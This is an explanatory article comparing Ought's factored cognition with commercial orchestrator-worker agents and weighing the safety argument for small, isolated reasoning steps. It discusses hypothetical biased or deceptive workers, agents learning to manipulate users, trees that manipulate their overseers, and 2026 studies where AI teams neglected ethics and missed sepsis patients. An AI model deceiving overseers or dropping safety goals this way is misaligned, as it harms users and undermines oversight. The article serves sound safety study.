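# Orchestrator-worker AI agents and the safety argument for factored cognition

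## What factored cognition and orchestrator-worker agents are

Factored cognition is the idea of breaking a complex thinking task into many small, mostly independent pieces and giving each piece to a separate worker. The name also refers to the research question of how far this approach can go and which problems are hard to break up this way. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, developed the idea in the late 2010s as part of a plan for AI systems that people would have good reason to trust. Orchestrator-worker agents are commercial AI products with a similar structure. One language model, the orchestrator, splits a user's request into parts. Other model instances, the workers, carry out the parts, and the orchestrator combines their results. The division of the task, including the instructions for each part, is called the decomposition.

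Factored cognition and orchestrator-worker agents are similar in outline, but whether a safety argument for the first also applies to the second depends on the details of how each works.

### Agents, contexts and tools

A language model takes in text and produces more text, in units called tokens (words or pieces of words). Its context is all the text it can use when producing its next output, which usually includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents, and what the model has written so far. The context window is the maximum size of the context. Many models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

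A language model on its own can only produce text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds tools, such as a web search or a file reader, and a program that runs them. For example, the model writes a search query, the program runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model reads them and writes its next request. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model chooses each tool call based on what the last one returned, so the developer does not fix the sequence of steps in advance.

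### Ought's workspaces

In Ought's original design the workers were people. Ought (2018) built it around the workspace, a place where one person sees one question and tries to make progress on it. The person has three possible actions:

- reply to the question;
- write notes on a scratchpad;
- ask a sub-question.

A different person answers each sub-question in a new workspace with the same three actions, and may ask further sub-questions. The questions form a tree, with the original question at the root. Each workspace has a budget, which its worker divides among the sub-questions, and this controls the size of the tree.

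Workspaces are isolated, so a worker can affect other workers only through recorded questions and answers. Ought also proposed a short time limit for each workspace, for example 15 minutes. Because each workspace gets a new person and only a few minutes, nobody can build up an understanding of the problem that isn't in the record. A worker is bounded if its task, time, tools and authority are all small and fixed in advance. Ought's limit is a bound on time.

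This design would be nearly useless for large material if questions could contain only plain text, because a worker cannot paste a whole novel into a sub-question. Ought's solution was the pointer, a short reference to a larger object. A worker can ask "Why did the protagonist crash the car in #1?", where #1 stands for the book, and can pass #1 to other workers without reading the book. Answers can also contain pointers, so a reply can be as long as an essay or a database.

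Ought also stated the design more exactly. A context is a frozen version of a workspace. The human worker is a stateless function from contexts to actions, meaning that its output depends only on the context it is given. A transition function takes a context and an action and returns new contexts. If the action is to ask a sub-question, the transition function returns the parent workspace, now with a reference to the sub-question, and a fresh workspace for the sub-question. Applying the two functions repeatedly grows the tree.

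In principle such a tree can run any algorithm, since workers can follow the rules of a programming language one small step at a time. Ought concluded that if factored cognition fails on some problem, it fails because workers with a few minutes each can't come up with the right program, even though the tree could run it. Ought expected trouble with problems from the middle of a mathematics textbook, where an ordinary reader draws on weeks of practice. In 2018, Ought was unsure how a series of workers new to the problem could replace that practice.

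### Amplification and distillation

Factored cognition is a way of dividing up work, so a developer still needs a method for using it to train an AI system. The method Ought had in mind alternates between two steps.

Amplification makes an agent more capable by letting it delegate sub-questions to copies of itself or other agents. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you see its answer immediately. This is one step of amplification. If each copy can delegate to 100 copies of its own, you have 10,100 assistants, and a third layer brings the number above a million. Let H(Q, X) be the answer a person H gives to question Q when H may consult a helper X, and let A₀ be H with no help. Then each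 step of amplification gives Aₙ₊₁(Q) = H(Q, Aₙ).

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sat on Ought's board, had already described the result of continuing this forever. He imagined a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It satisfies HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH), so another step of amplification changes nothing. Nobody can build HCH, but Christiano offered it as a precise, if flawed, way to define what a person's judgment would be after unlimited help in thinking.

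Distillation reduces the work of running a large tree by training a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slow, amplified system. For example, a person with two helpers forms a tree of three. A developer trains a model on the trio's answers to a set of questions, then replaces each helper with a copy of the model. If the training is faithful, each new helper answers as well as the whole earlier trio, so the new trio performs like a tree of seven. Another round gives the equivalent of fifteen. In a post for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei said the scheme was meant to train AI on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge directly. In 2018, Ought thought that distillation in rich domains needed much better machine learning than anyone had. It also pointed out that a distilled model copies the tree's answers, not the steps that led to them.

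### Anthropic's Research system

The orchestrator-worker pattern came out of product engineering. A clear example is Research, a feature that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described in June 2025. It answers complicated questions by searching the web and the user's connected files.

A run starts when the user submits a query. The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, plans how to approach it and saves the plan outside its context, so that the plan isn't lost if the context grows past 200,000 tokens and the system cuts it off. (The saved plan serves a single run. Some agents also have persistent memory, which is text that a worker or orchestrator writes in one run and reads in a later one.) The orchestrator then creates workers, called subagents in product documentation, and sends each one a description of its part. The workers run in parallel, each with its own context.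 A worker searches, reads the results, reasons about what is still missing, searches again, and then sends its findings to the orchestrator.

The orchestrator combines the findings and decides whether they are sufficient. If not, it changes its strategy or creates more workers. Once they are, it passes them to a separate citation agent, which matches claims in the finished text to their sources.

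The workers' results depend heavily on how the orchestrator words its delegation messages. At first, Anthropic let the orchestrator write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one run, a worker studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now wants every message to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

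Other products use this pattern too. OpenAI offers it to outside developers through its Agents API, whose examples use GPT-6 Astra. A main agent creates subagents, each with its own context, and combines their results. By default, up to six subagents can run at once. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a subagent can take over a side task that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results or logs. It works in its own context and, according to Anthropic, returns only a summary.

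### One task in both designs

Anthropic illustrates the strengths of Research with a query to identify all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The query suits both designs. The sector has a definite boundary because each company has an eight-digit classification code, which begins with 45 for information-technology companies such as Nvidia, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *An Overview of GICS and S&P U.S. Sector & Select Industry Indices* (2026). But the answer is long. *Board Composition* (2026), which summarises a report by the recruiting firm Spencer Stuart, gives a total of 5,204 directors for the S&P 500, or about ten per board, and 0.7 new directors per board in 2026. If the sector has seventy companies, the full list has around seven hundred names, and a list from a year ago would lack about fifty of them.

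In Ought's design, the root question would arrive with pointers to the material: #1 for the index's list of companies with their codes, #2 for a collection of company filings. The tree might look like this, with replies after the arrows:

- Who sits on the boards of the information-technology companies in #1, according to #2? → #4
  - Which companies in #1 have a code that begins with 45? → #3, a list of seventy
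  - What is the result of asking "Who sits on this company's board, according to #2?" about every item in #3? → #4, a list of seventy boards
    - What is the result for the first half of #3?
      - (further halvings, down to a single company)
        - Who sits on Nvidia's board, according to #2?
          - Which document in #2 is Nvidia's latest proxy statement, the notice that goes to shareholders before a vote? → #5
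          - Whom does #5 list as directors?
          - Does #2 show any change to Nvidia's board since the date of #5?
    - What is the result for the second half of #3?

Splitting the list takes 69 workspaces, the companies take 70, and the three small questions about each company take 210. The root and the question about codes bring the total to 351, or more if one person can't sort the whole index in 15 minutes. Each person who splits a list only cuts it in two, passes on both halves with the same question, and joins the replies, so they don't need to know that the list concerns boards, or even companies. The root worker could also use part of the budget to ask first, "What approach should we take to this problem?", and then ask a second worker to carry out the suggested approach.

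Research handled the query successfully in Anthropic's tests, while a single agent that searched step by step failed to find the answer. Anthropic did not publish the messages from that run, but it did publish the system's prompts, which ArthurChiao (2025), in *[译] Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的(2025)*, reproduced with a Chinese translation of Anthropic's post. They include a near twin of the task: for the birthplaces and ages of the Fortune 500's chief executives, the prompt suggests ten workers with fifty executives each. For a comparison of tax systems across the European Union, it suggests that one worker first fetch the list of member countries. If the orchestrator followed both examples, it would send out one worker for the list of seventy companies and then ten more with seven companies each. One of those ten might receive a message like this:

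> Find the current board members of Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Broadcom, Oracle, Salesforce and Adobe. Our user wants the boards of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, but other workers are covering the rest, so research only these seven. Use web search and web fetch. Start from each company's investor-relations page and latest proxy statement, and prefer these to news sites. Check whether anyone has joined or left since the proxy statement. Return one list per company, with full names and the page that supports each list.

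The worker would then search for a short query such as "Nvidia board of directors", open the most promising page, record the names, and move on to Microsoft. At one search and one page per company, it would make 14 tool calls. Under the prompt reproduced by ArthurChiao, workers stop gathering at around 15 calls and can make at most 20, so few are left for a company with a confusing website. When the ten reports came in, the orchestrator would look for gaps and contradictions, perhaps send another worker to find a missing board, and write the final list itself, since its prompt forbids delegating that job. The citation agent would then add the sources. It may not change the text, and the system rejects its output if it does.

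Diagrams of the two runs would look nearly the same. Each has one question at the top, a step that finds the companies, the same small job repeated for each company, and answers passed back up.

The designers had different aims, however. Ought's primer *Factored Cognition* (2022) contrasts two ways to supervise a machine-learning system. In process-based supervision, an overseer approves or rejects each reasoning step. In outcome-based supervision, only the final result counts. Ought wanted reasoning in explicit steps to make process-based supervision possible, and it expected a system made of steps that people endorse to be easier to trust. Speed hardly mattered to Ought, because a distilled model would eventually replace the slow tree. Anthropic wanted to answer, within minutes, questions that involve more reading than one context can hold. Extra workers gave it more contexts and parallel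 searches but used considerably more tokens.

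## The argument that small, isolated reasoning steps are safe

Ought preferred process-based supervision because it worried about alignment. A system is aligned if it is trying to do what the people it serves want. Two systems can produce equally good results in training while trying to do different things, and an overseer who sees only the results can't tell them apart. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) gave the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. It takes ten years to find out which design works better, so a developer would be tempted to reward something quicker to measure. They warned that an agent trained hard on users' reported satisfaction might learn to deceive or manipulate the users.

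If a system consists of reasoning steps that people endorse, Ought's founder Andreas Stuhlmüller argued in 2018, any bad outcome would have to come about through a sequence of endorsed steps. He put this in a few sentences, without separate premises. Spelled out, the argument needs six:

1. Each worker is stateless.
2. Each worker is bounded.
3. Each worker is isolated.
4. People can read the decomposition.
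5. People endorse the process that chose the decomposition.
6. Someone can check each sub-answer.

The transit comparison helps show which danger each premise removes. Christiano and colleagues split the comparison into questions about usefulness, total cost and possible risks, then split cost into parts such as construction, maintenance and disruption. Suppose the person estimating maintenance costs secretly wants the first design to win.

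A stateless worker keeps no memory between tasks, so it can't build up hidden state. A person who had spent months on a project might notice that nobody checks the maintenance figures, and could exploit this without ever writing it down. A stateless worker sees only its question and the material supplied with it. But when the workers are copies of one AI model, they share any tendencies the model picked up in training, and a fresh context doesn't remove those.

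Boundedness rules out long-range plans by a single worker. To decide the whole comparison, the biased worker would have to skew several estimates and perhaps the final weighing too. But the worker has 15 minutes, one estimate to make and no authority over other workers, so it can get only one number wrong.

Without isolation, several biased workers could still divide a plan among themselves. Isolated workers can't talk in private or leave files for one another, so a plan that outlasts one worker must pass through the recorded questions and answers.

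The decomposition must be readable because a record only helps if people can follow it. If one sub-question covers the first design's maintenance costs over ten years and another covers the second's over thirty, a reviewer can spot the bias without checking any figures.

Endorsement guards against harmful procedures made of harmless-looking steps. William Saunders, who wrote several explanations of Christiano's scheme, gave the example of an assistant deciding what to do for its user. It might ask what the user's values are, and then which action is best by those values. Both questions look sensible, but together they produce an action optimised for a rough model of the user's values, and that action may be badly wrong where the model is wrong. People therefore have to endorse the procedure as a whole, which takes more expertise than approving each question.

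Checking catches false sub-answers, whether they come from bias or from honest mistakes. Mistakes matter more as the tree grows. If each of the 351 workspaces in the tree for the S&P 500 boards had an independent 1% chance of an error, the chance of no errors would be 0.99³⁵¹, or about 3%. In that task a wrong answer about Nvidia spoils only Nvidia's list, but in a long chain of reasoning it can spoil everything above it. Stuhlmüller worried about this with automated workers in particular, because even a low rate of inappropriate actions could cascade. Checks can also fail, for instance on obfuscated arguments, which are wrong somewhere even though no single step looks wrong.

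### What the conclusion leaves open

Stuhlmüller said his conclusion was far from a guarantee of good behaviour, since people sometimes endorse bad reasoning, but he considered it a much better starting point than training on results. He also left open what instructions the human workers would need to keep a very large tree safe, and whether small differences in the setup would lead to wildly different behaviour.

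He later corrected his presentation, writing that factored cognition isn't an approach to alignment on its own. He thought the talk had also mixed up separate ideas: supervising an agent's individual steps, training a network to match the answers of a whole tree, and looking inside that network to see whether it had learned the right thing.

Saunders examined more closely what endorsement requires. He imagined different ways to staff HCH, Christiano's endless tree of people consulting people. In one, Bob, a well-meaning person hired online, splits questions as he sees fit. In another, a team of AI safety researchers led by Alice writes a table of 100 million possible questions, each with sub-questions and a rule for combining their answers. In a third, Alice's team writes a manual, studies how people like Bob apply it, and monitors Bob's work.

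Saunders thought Bob's good intentions weren't enough to justify trust, because a large enough tree of Bobs might hand control to an unsafe computation, on purpose or by accident. He put more weight on the preparation by Alice's team. A reader objected that this gives up part of the original appeal, which was that researchers wouldn't have to notice and solve every critical problem before building the system. Saunders partly agreed but pointed out that a person with a manual can still catch a mistake that a table would miss. An orchestrator that invents a decomposition for each request is like Bob with a very short manual, which is the developer's prompt.

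Isolation also has a weakness, because a recorded message can itself do harm. A question might contain a misleading argument or a threat that corrupts the worker who reads it, and that worker might pass it on. Christiano proposed restricting what a worker can see at once to a limited set of possible inputs, then verifying that none of them is dangerous. He guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Saunders converted these figures to message lengths of roughly 10 and 38 words of typical English. The sample message to the worker who researches Nvidia's board has about 90 words.

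Such a narrow view changes the kind of reasoning that people are endorsing. Anyone can recognise a cat in a photograph, but workers who each see only a few pixels must identify it from claims such as "these two lines meet at 60 degrees". They can't use the tacit knowledge that people bring to a whole picture. Saunders concluded that humans must first work out how to reason explicitly, and that the system learns from this explicit reasoning rather than from how they ordinarily reason. The safety argument can therefore rely less on ordinary human good sense as the limit on messages gets tighter.

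### Training with a tree and running one

The small steps were also meant to produce training data. Ought wanted to train machine-learning systems to deliberate, and the only concrete way it knew to get the data was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. Amplification was likewise mainly a way to produce good answers for a model to learn from.

Christiano and colleagues built a small version. An expert H trains a model X through four processes that run side by side:

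- H answers questions by putting sub-questions to copies of X, and the program records every choice H makes.
- A second model, H′, learns to imitate those choices, to save the expert's time.
- H′ and X together answer many more questions.
- X learns to give those answers directly.

At first X answers at random, so H can rely only on H's own knowledge. X learns the simplest answers, which lets H handle slightly harder questions. X then learns from those answers, and the process repeats, so X's training target keeps improving as X does.

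They tried this on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the human expert. In one, the model sees a rule σ for rearranging 64 items and must say where item x ends up after many repetitions. The program splits the question in half, using σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). It first asks where x goes after k rearrangements, then where the item in that position goes after k more. The model learned all five problems nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposition program per problem, while the model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of them.

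These results support amplification as a training method. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The results also provide very little evidence about safety, because a question about rearranging items has one right answer and involves no conflict of values.

The tree is used only during training, and Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as "discarded as an artifact of training". They expected X to find its own methods, perhaps solving as a whole a problem that H had divided. They counted this as a strength, since solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient. But it leaves a serious gap in the safety argument, because Stuhlmüller's conclusion covers only the tree's steps, and the distilled model may use steps that nobody has seen or endorsed.

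Stuhlmüller therefore expected distillation to need help from adversarial training and interpretability. In adversarial training, a developer searches for inputs that make the model behave badly, often using a second model, and trains on them. Christiano explained why this can't be enough by itself. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, the thirtieth takes 34 years, and the model may encounter it in use before then. Christiano hoped that interpretability research, which examines a network's internal workings, could reveal that a model behaves well only under certain conditions, before those conditions change.

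An orchestrator, by contrast, runs finished models. The developer arranges them in a new tree for each request, and no distillation follows. This helps an overseer in one respect, because the tree exists while the system is working and its questions and answers can be logged. But each worker is already an opaque model, so the overseer can't read the steps inside it, and its training usually included rewards for results.

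Cost is another reason the two designs differ. Christiano and colleagues needed a tree to do only slightly better than a single model, say by 10%, to get a useful training signal. A company that runs a tree for every request pays for the whole tree each time, so it has a reason to prefer fewer workers with larger tasks.

### Capability and alignment as separate claims

Ajeya Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, listed what the full scheme would need. Each round produces a new model from the last: Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ)). The safety case works like a proof by induction. If the first model is aligned, and amplification and distillation always preserve alignment, then every later model is aligned too. A single layer of workers under an orchestrator uses amplification once and doesn't use distillation, so its safety case requires only that the starting models are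 aligned and that amplification preserves their alignment.

Cotra's remaining assumption, about capability, is that at least some human experts can reach arbitrarily high performance by repeatedly amplifying themselves. Whether hard tasks can be divided into small enough steps for this is an empirical question, and showing that they can wouldn't establish that the resulting system is aligned. A tree of workers might be very capable and still dangerous, or safe but too weak to be useful. Ought's observation that its trees can run any algorithm supports the capability claim, but it also means that they can run harmful algorithms.

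To illustrate why amplification might preserve alignment, Cotra described a personal assistant who delegates to copies of an earlier AI assistant. One copy schedules meetings, another orders lunch, and a third balances the client's budget. Each copy still acts as a human assistant would, so Cotra hoped that the combination would serve the client too, and listed this among the assumptions.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* rejects "preserve alignment" as a concept. It also notes that informal descriptions of the scheme tend to give each generation more important or more general tasks than the one before. A model that orders lunch exactly as the client would like hasn't shown how it would handle the client's business, so "aligned" may mean something different at each step of the induction.

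### Whether good parts make a good whole

In March 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged Christiano on the amplification step. He asked Christiano to imagine good, moral people operating the parts of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. None of them sees what the machine is computing, so their goodness can't affect the result. Letting them break the rules on moral grounds doesn't help, because they can't tell when writing a different symbol would do any good.

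Yudkowsky called such a system a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows written rules to produce Chinese sentences he doesn't understand. He argued that an agent's alignment extends only to what the agent understands. He imagined workers who start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra in the single day they have. If a tree of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that depends on calculus, no individual worker would understand the invention well enough to judge whether the tree was using it for good or ill.

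Christiano replied that he had never argued that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought that specific optimisation pressures within a system cause misalignment. His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no such pressures, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing any, and repeat. He accepted that aligned agents can still carry out unaligned optimisation, in which case the scheme would face the original problem again.

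In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a large enough tree could end up searching for whatever answers win its workers' approval. If the search became much smarter than the workers, he expected it to find answers that manipulate them, even if every worker was honest. Christiano's defence therefore depends on whether trees can become highly capable without relying on such searches. He saw this as a disagreement about how far thinking can be decomposed, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle it. Although the capability and alignment claims are separate, here the same methods must both make a tree capable and keep it safe.

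Recent experiments on teams of already trained models test the simpler idea that a team of well-behaved models will also behave well. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams running on the same model twelve tasks that each set a business goal against an ethical concern. Ten tasks called for consulting proposals and two for software. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. On the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents also refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals.

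Judging from the transcripts, the division of work was partly to blame. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering them. Constraints that the manager left out of a sub-task's description tended to be lost. Shen and colleagues concluded that "alignment does not compose by default". But the effect varied by model. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed on the consulting tasks but stayed the same size on a news recommender, and two GPT models showed no consistent gap.

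In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a team that looks more like an orchestrator with workers. A project manager splits a programming job among eight coders, who share files but can't message one another. In one task, they write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. It can't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Even a program that treated 27 of those 28 and nobody else would average $1,445 per patient.

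Teams gave the patients less weight than single agents did when settling the conflict. With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was five points or less for the two least capable models. On a news recommender, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A model's behaviour alone, or even in a team on another task, was therefore a poor guide to what a team would do.

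Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. Those who did discover this were less likely to try to fix it. The gap averaged 24 points across models, but fell to about four once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviours explained the recommender results less clearly.

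Neither experiment tests Ought's design, since the coders shared files and the consulting agents sent each other emails. But Ought deliberately gives its workers the same narrow view that caused trouble in the experiments, describing them as agents "who don't know the big picture". The results fit Yudkowsky's point that agents can apply their values only to what they understand. They fit Christiano's diagnosis less well. He was most interested in failures where a system applies its intelligence to a bad end, but no agent here was searching for ways to miss sepsis cases, and the safety goal was lost because of how the work was divided.

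Having coders review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a coder designated as safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. That coder has far more knowledge and authority than a bounded worker should. If an orchestrator's workers are to stay narrow, someone else has to judge the whole. In Ought's design, a person outside the tree could do this by reading the decomposition and deciding whether to endorse it.

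## Stateless workers: fresh contexts, copied contexts and stored notes

The first premise of the safety argument is that each worker is stateless, which for Ought meant that the worker is a fixed map from contexts to actions. The contexts never change. A worker that writes on the scratchpad creates a new context, and the old one stays in the record.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an exact definition for them needs probabilities. Let c be the context, a the worker's next action, and h everything that happened earlier, including the worker's previous tasks. The worker is stateless if, for every history h,

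P(a | c, h) = P(a | c).

In other words, once you know the context, knowing the history doesn't help you predict the action.

A saved context then contains everything that shaped the action apart from the worker itself, so anyone can run the step again. Ought's simplest plan for automation relied on a worker's past not affecting the action. Before showing a context to a person, the program would check whether someone had already seen it and, if so, reuse that person's action. This would save a lot of work on routine steps, such as checking whether a list is empty.

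Human workers remember things, and Ought meant its short workspaces to stop "unobserved latent state" from building up. For example, people who fact-check a politician's statement seem to adjust an internal picture with each piece of evidence, and they find some of their rules of thumb hard to put into words. In a tree of short workspaces, a worker has to write the evidence down or the next worker never learns of it. Some useful thinking may be lost too, since people sometimes give up on a puzzle and see the answer in the shower the next day. Ought planned to test whether a tree of workers could solve such puzzles if nobody spent more than 15 minutes on them.

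### Levels of statelessness

An AI agent can keep state in four places:

- the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets;
- the context;
- stored notes, which a program or the model can add to a later context;
- the outside world, such as files and websites that workers change (this is a matter of isolation).

The map is fixed because the model's weights don't change while it works, but a product can replace the model partway through a task. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the guide to workers in Claude Code, users can list fallback models in case their first choice is unavailable. The worker then continues its task on a different model, and a warning at the top of its report names the new model.

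With fixed weights, a language model computes each output from its context alone. Every agent built on one therefore meets Ought's definition, even an agent with weeks of project history in a context of a million tokens. The definition rules out very little unless a developer also limits what goes into the context. It helps to separate three levels:

- A worker is stateless per output if each output depends only on its context.
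- It is stateless per task if its context also starts with nothing from earlier tasks except what the question supplies.
- It is stateless per run if, in addition, no notes from earlier runs reach it.

Ought's workers were meant to reach all three levels. Claude Code's workers all reach the first but differ on the other two. In this table, a run is one Claude Code session.

| Kind of worker | What it has from earlier tasks | What it has from earlier runs |
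| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh | Only what the orchestrator puts in its message | Sometimes, standing instructions that Claude helped write |
| Fork | The orchestrator's whole conversation | The orchestrator's stored notes, by default |
| Resumed | Its own whole history | Nothing more, unless the user reopens an old session |
| Fresh, with a memory directory | The orchestrator's message and its predecessors' notes | Its predecessors' notes |

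### Fresh workers

A fresh worker in Claude Code doesn't see the conversation so far or the files that the orchestrator has read, but its context "isn't empty", as Anthropic wrote in its guide for developers. The orchestrator writes it a message describing the task. Claude Code adds the standing instructions for that type of worker, some details about the computer, a snapshot of the code repository's state, and any reusable instructions listed in the worker's definition.

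Most fresh workers also receive the project's CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions for every session. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, one command makes Claude generate a first version from the code, and users can ask Claude to add to it later. A fresh worker may therefore begin with text that Claude wrote weeks earlier, even though these files are supposed to come from the user.

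Two built-in workers, Explore and Plan, come closer to Ought's design. Explore searches code, and Plan gathers material for a plan. Both start without the CLAUDE.md files or the repository snapshot, and the orchestrator can't resume either worker after it finishes.

Even these workers collect state during a task, and a commercial task is usually much larger than one of Ought's questions. In the search for board members, one worker handled seven companies in a single growing context. Ought's tree would use 28 workspaces, four for each company. If a misleading page about Nvidia gave the worker a wrong idea of who counts as a director, that mistake could also affect the other six lists, whereas in Ought's tree it could affect only Nvidia's.

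Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming tool, also uses fresh workers, each with an independent context window, according to Google's *Subagents*. Google's announcement of the feature, *Subagents have arrived in Gemini CLI*, said this would keep the main session fast and focused, which is much the same reason that Anthropic gives for workers in Claude Code. The reason concerns speed and cost, so a company could drop fresh contexts whenever copying was cheaper.

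Starting fresh can waste work. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Is it possible to keep gemini-cli without merging it with antigravity-cli?*, one user complained that the workers in Antigravity, another Google programming tool, received a few files from a folder named "brain" but not what the main agent had already discovered, so they took many steps to find it again. This is one person's account, but any system with fresh workers will have the problem when the orchestrator's message leaves something out.

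### Copied and resumed contexts

A fork avoids the problem by starting with a copy of the orchestrator's instructions, tools and entire conversation. It works separately and sends back only its final result. Anthropic suggests forks for tasks that would take too much background to explain, or for trying several approaches from the same starting point. As of November 2026, Claude can start a fork without being asked, unless the user turns this off. A fork can also be cheaper than a fresh worker that needs the same material, because the system can reuse the computation it already did on the copied text.

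A fork is stateless per output, since the copied conversation is part of its context. But it has the kind of background that Ought wanted to keep from workers. In the transit comparison, the biased worker estimating maintenance costs wouldn't know whether anyone will check its estimate if it started with a fresh context, but if the subject had come up in the conversation, a fork would know.

A copied context can also confuse a worker about its role. Trellis, a third-party add-on for coding agents, reported this failure in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. By default, a new Codex worker received the orchestrator's whole transcript, including the commands that had created other workers. The project's instructions said to wait for any workers one had created. The new worker applied this rule to itself and waited for work that would never arrive. One of its commands set a waiting time of eight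 minutes. Trellis responded only by adding a prompt instruction that told the orchestrator always to create workers without the transcript, so the orchestrator could still fail to follow it.

The orchestrator can resume a finished Claude Code worker by sending it another message, and the worker continues with its full history of tool calls, results and reasoning. OpenAI's tools also allow this. In the multi-agent mode of OpenAI's developer interface, an orchestrator can give a finished worker a new task, or interrupt a worker without deleting its context. OpenAI's Codex guide, *Subagents*, describes workers as separate threads that can take follow-up instructions.

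Ought's workers could also return to a question after someone had answered a sub-question, but the new context held only the question, the scratchpad and the answers. A resumed AI worker gets back every page it read and every idea it tried, and it can continue through a series of follow-up tasks. The more tasks it does this way, the more it resembles a person who has spent months on a project.

The resumed history is recorded, but a developer can't always read all of it. In sample code from OpenAI, the developer's program saves each agent's output, including its encrypted reasoning, and sends it back with the next request. The developer has a complete copy of this state and can delete it, but can't read the reasoning.

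Codex also has an experimental feature that is much closer to Ought's tree. A user supplies a table, and Codex creates one worker for each row, giving each worker the same instruction and the details from its row. Each worker must report exactly once. In the board members example, a table of seventy companies would produce seventy workers with one company each.

### Compaction and plans

A long task can fill a worker's context window. Claude Code then compacts the context by replacing the earlier conversation with a summary. In an example log entry from Anthropic, this happened at 167,189 tokens. After compaction, the worker depends on what the model included in the summary.

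A bad summary doesn't affect the instructions in a project's main CLAUDE.md file, because Claude Code rereads the whole file after each compaction. An instruction that the user gave only in conversation can disappear, and Anthropic advises users to put such instructions in the file. Shen and colleagues found a similar loss in teams of agents, where constraints that a manager left out of a task description tended to be lost. In compaction, however, the worker loses constraints it already had. Its transcript marks where each compaction happened, so an overseer can at least look for the point where a constraint was lost.

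The orchestrator in Anthropic's Research feature saves its plan at the start to guard against a similar loss. The saved plan carries state between two contexts of the same orchestrator within one run, but the workers remain stateless. Anthropic wrote that "agents are stateful and errors compound," because an agent keeps building on many earlier tool calls. Restarting after an error was expensive and frustrated users, so Anthropic's engineers built a system that resumes from where the error occurred. In Ought's tree, the program could give a failed workspace to somebody else with the same context, and little would be lost.

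A different design moves nearly all the state out of the workers. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, built a system with an orchestrator and three kinds of worker, which search the web, write code and read files. All of them write to a shared store, but only the orchestrator reads it. The store has four parts: an analysis of the user's query, previous steps, tool results and sub-goals. At each step, the orchestrator rebuilds its picture of the task from the store, so no agent has to maintain a running conversation. A worker can learn from another worker's notes only if the orchestrator passes the information on. An overseer can inspect the system's memory in one place.

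This didn't seem to make the system less capable. The experiment used Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. With explicit reasoning switched on for the orchestrator, a team of 8-billion-parameter models scored 23.0% on GAIA, a test of tasks that need tools. A single 32-billion-parameter agent with the same kind of reasoning and direct access to the tools scored the same, while the single 8-billion-parameter agent scored 21.8%. The team used 43% fewer tokens than the smaller agent because it worked from a compact summary instead of rereading the whole conversation at each step. But the team had both workers and a store, and the single agents had neither, so Żywot and colleagues don't show how much of the result came from the store. The models were also small, and the store lasted only for a single task.

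### Notes that outlast a run

Persistent memory is what stops a worker from being stateless per run. Claude Code has two forms of it.

Auto memory belongs to the main conversation and is on by default. Claude chooses what to save about the user's role and preferences, the user's corrections, decisions about ongoing work, and where to find outside information. Each new session starts with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever is shorter. The index points to longer notes, which Claude opens when it needs them. If the index gets too long, Claude Code prompts Claude to shorten it, which Claude may do by merging or dropping entries. Workers don't receive this memory unless they are forks.

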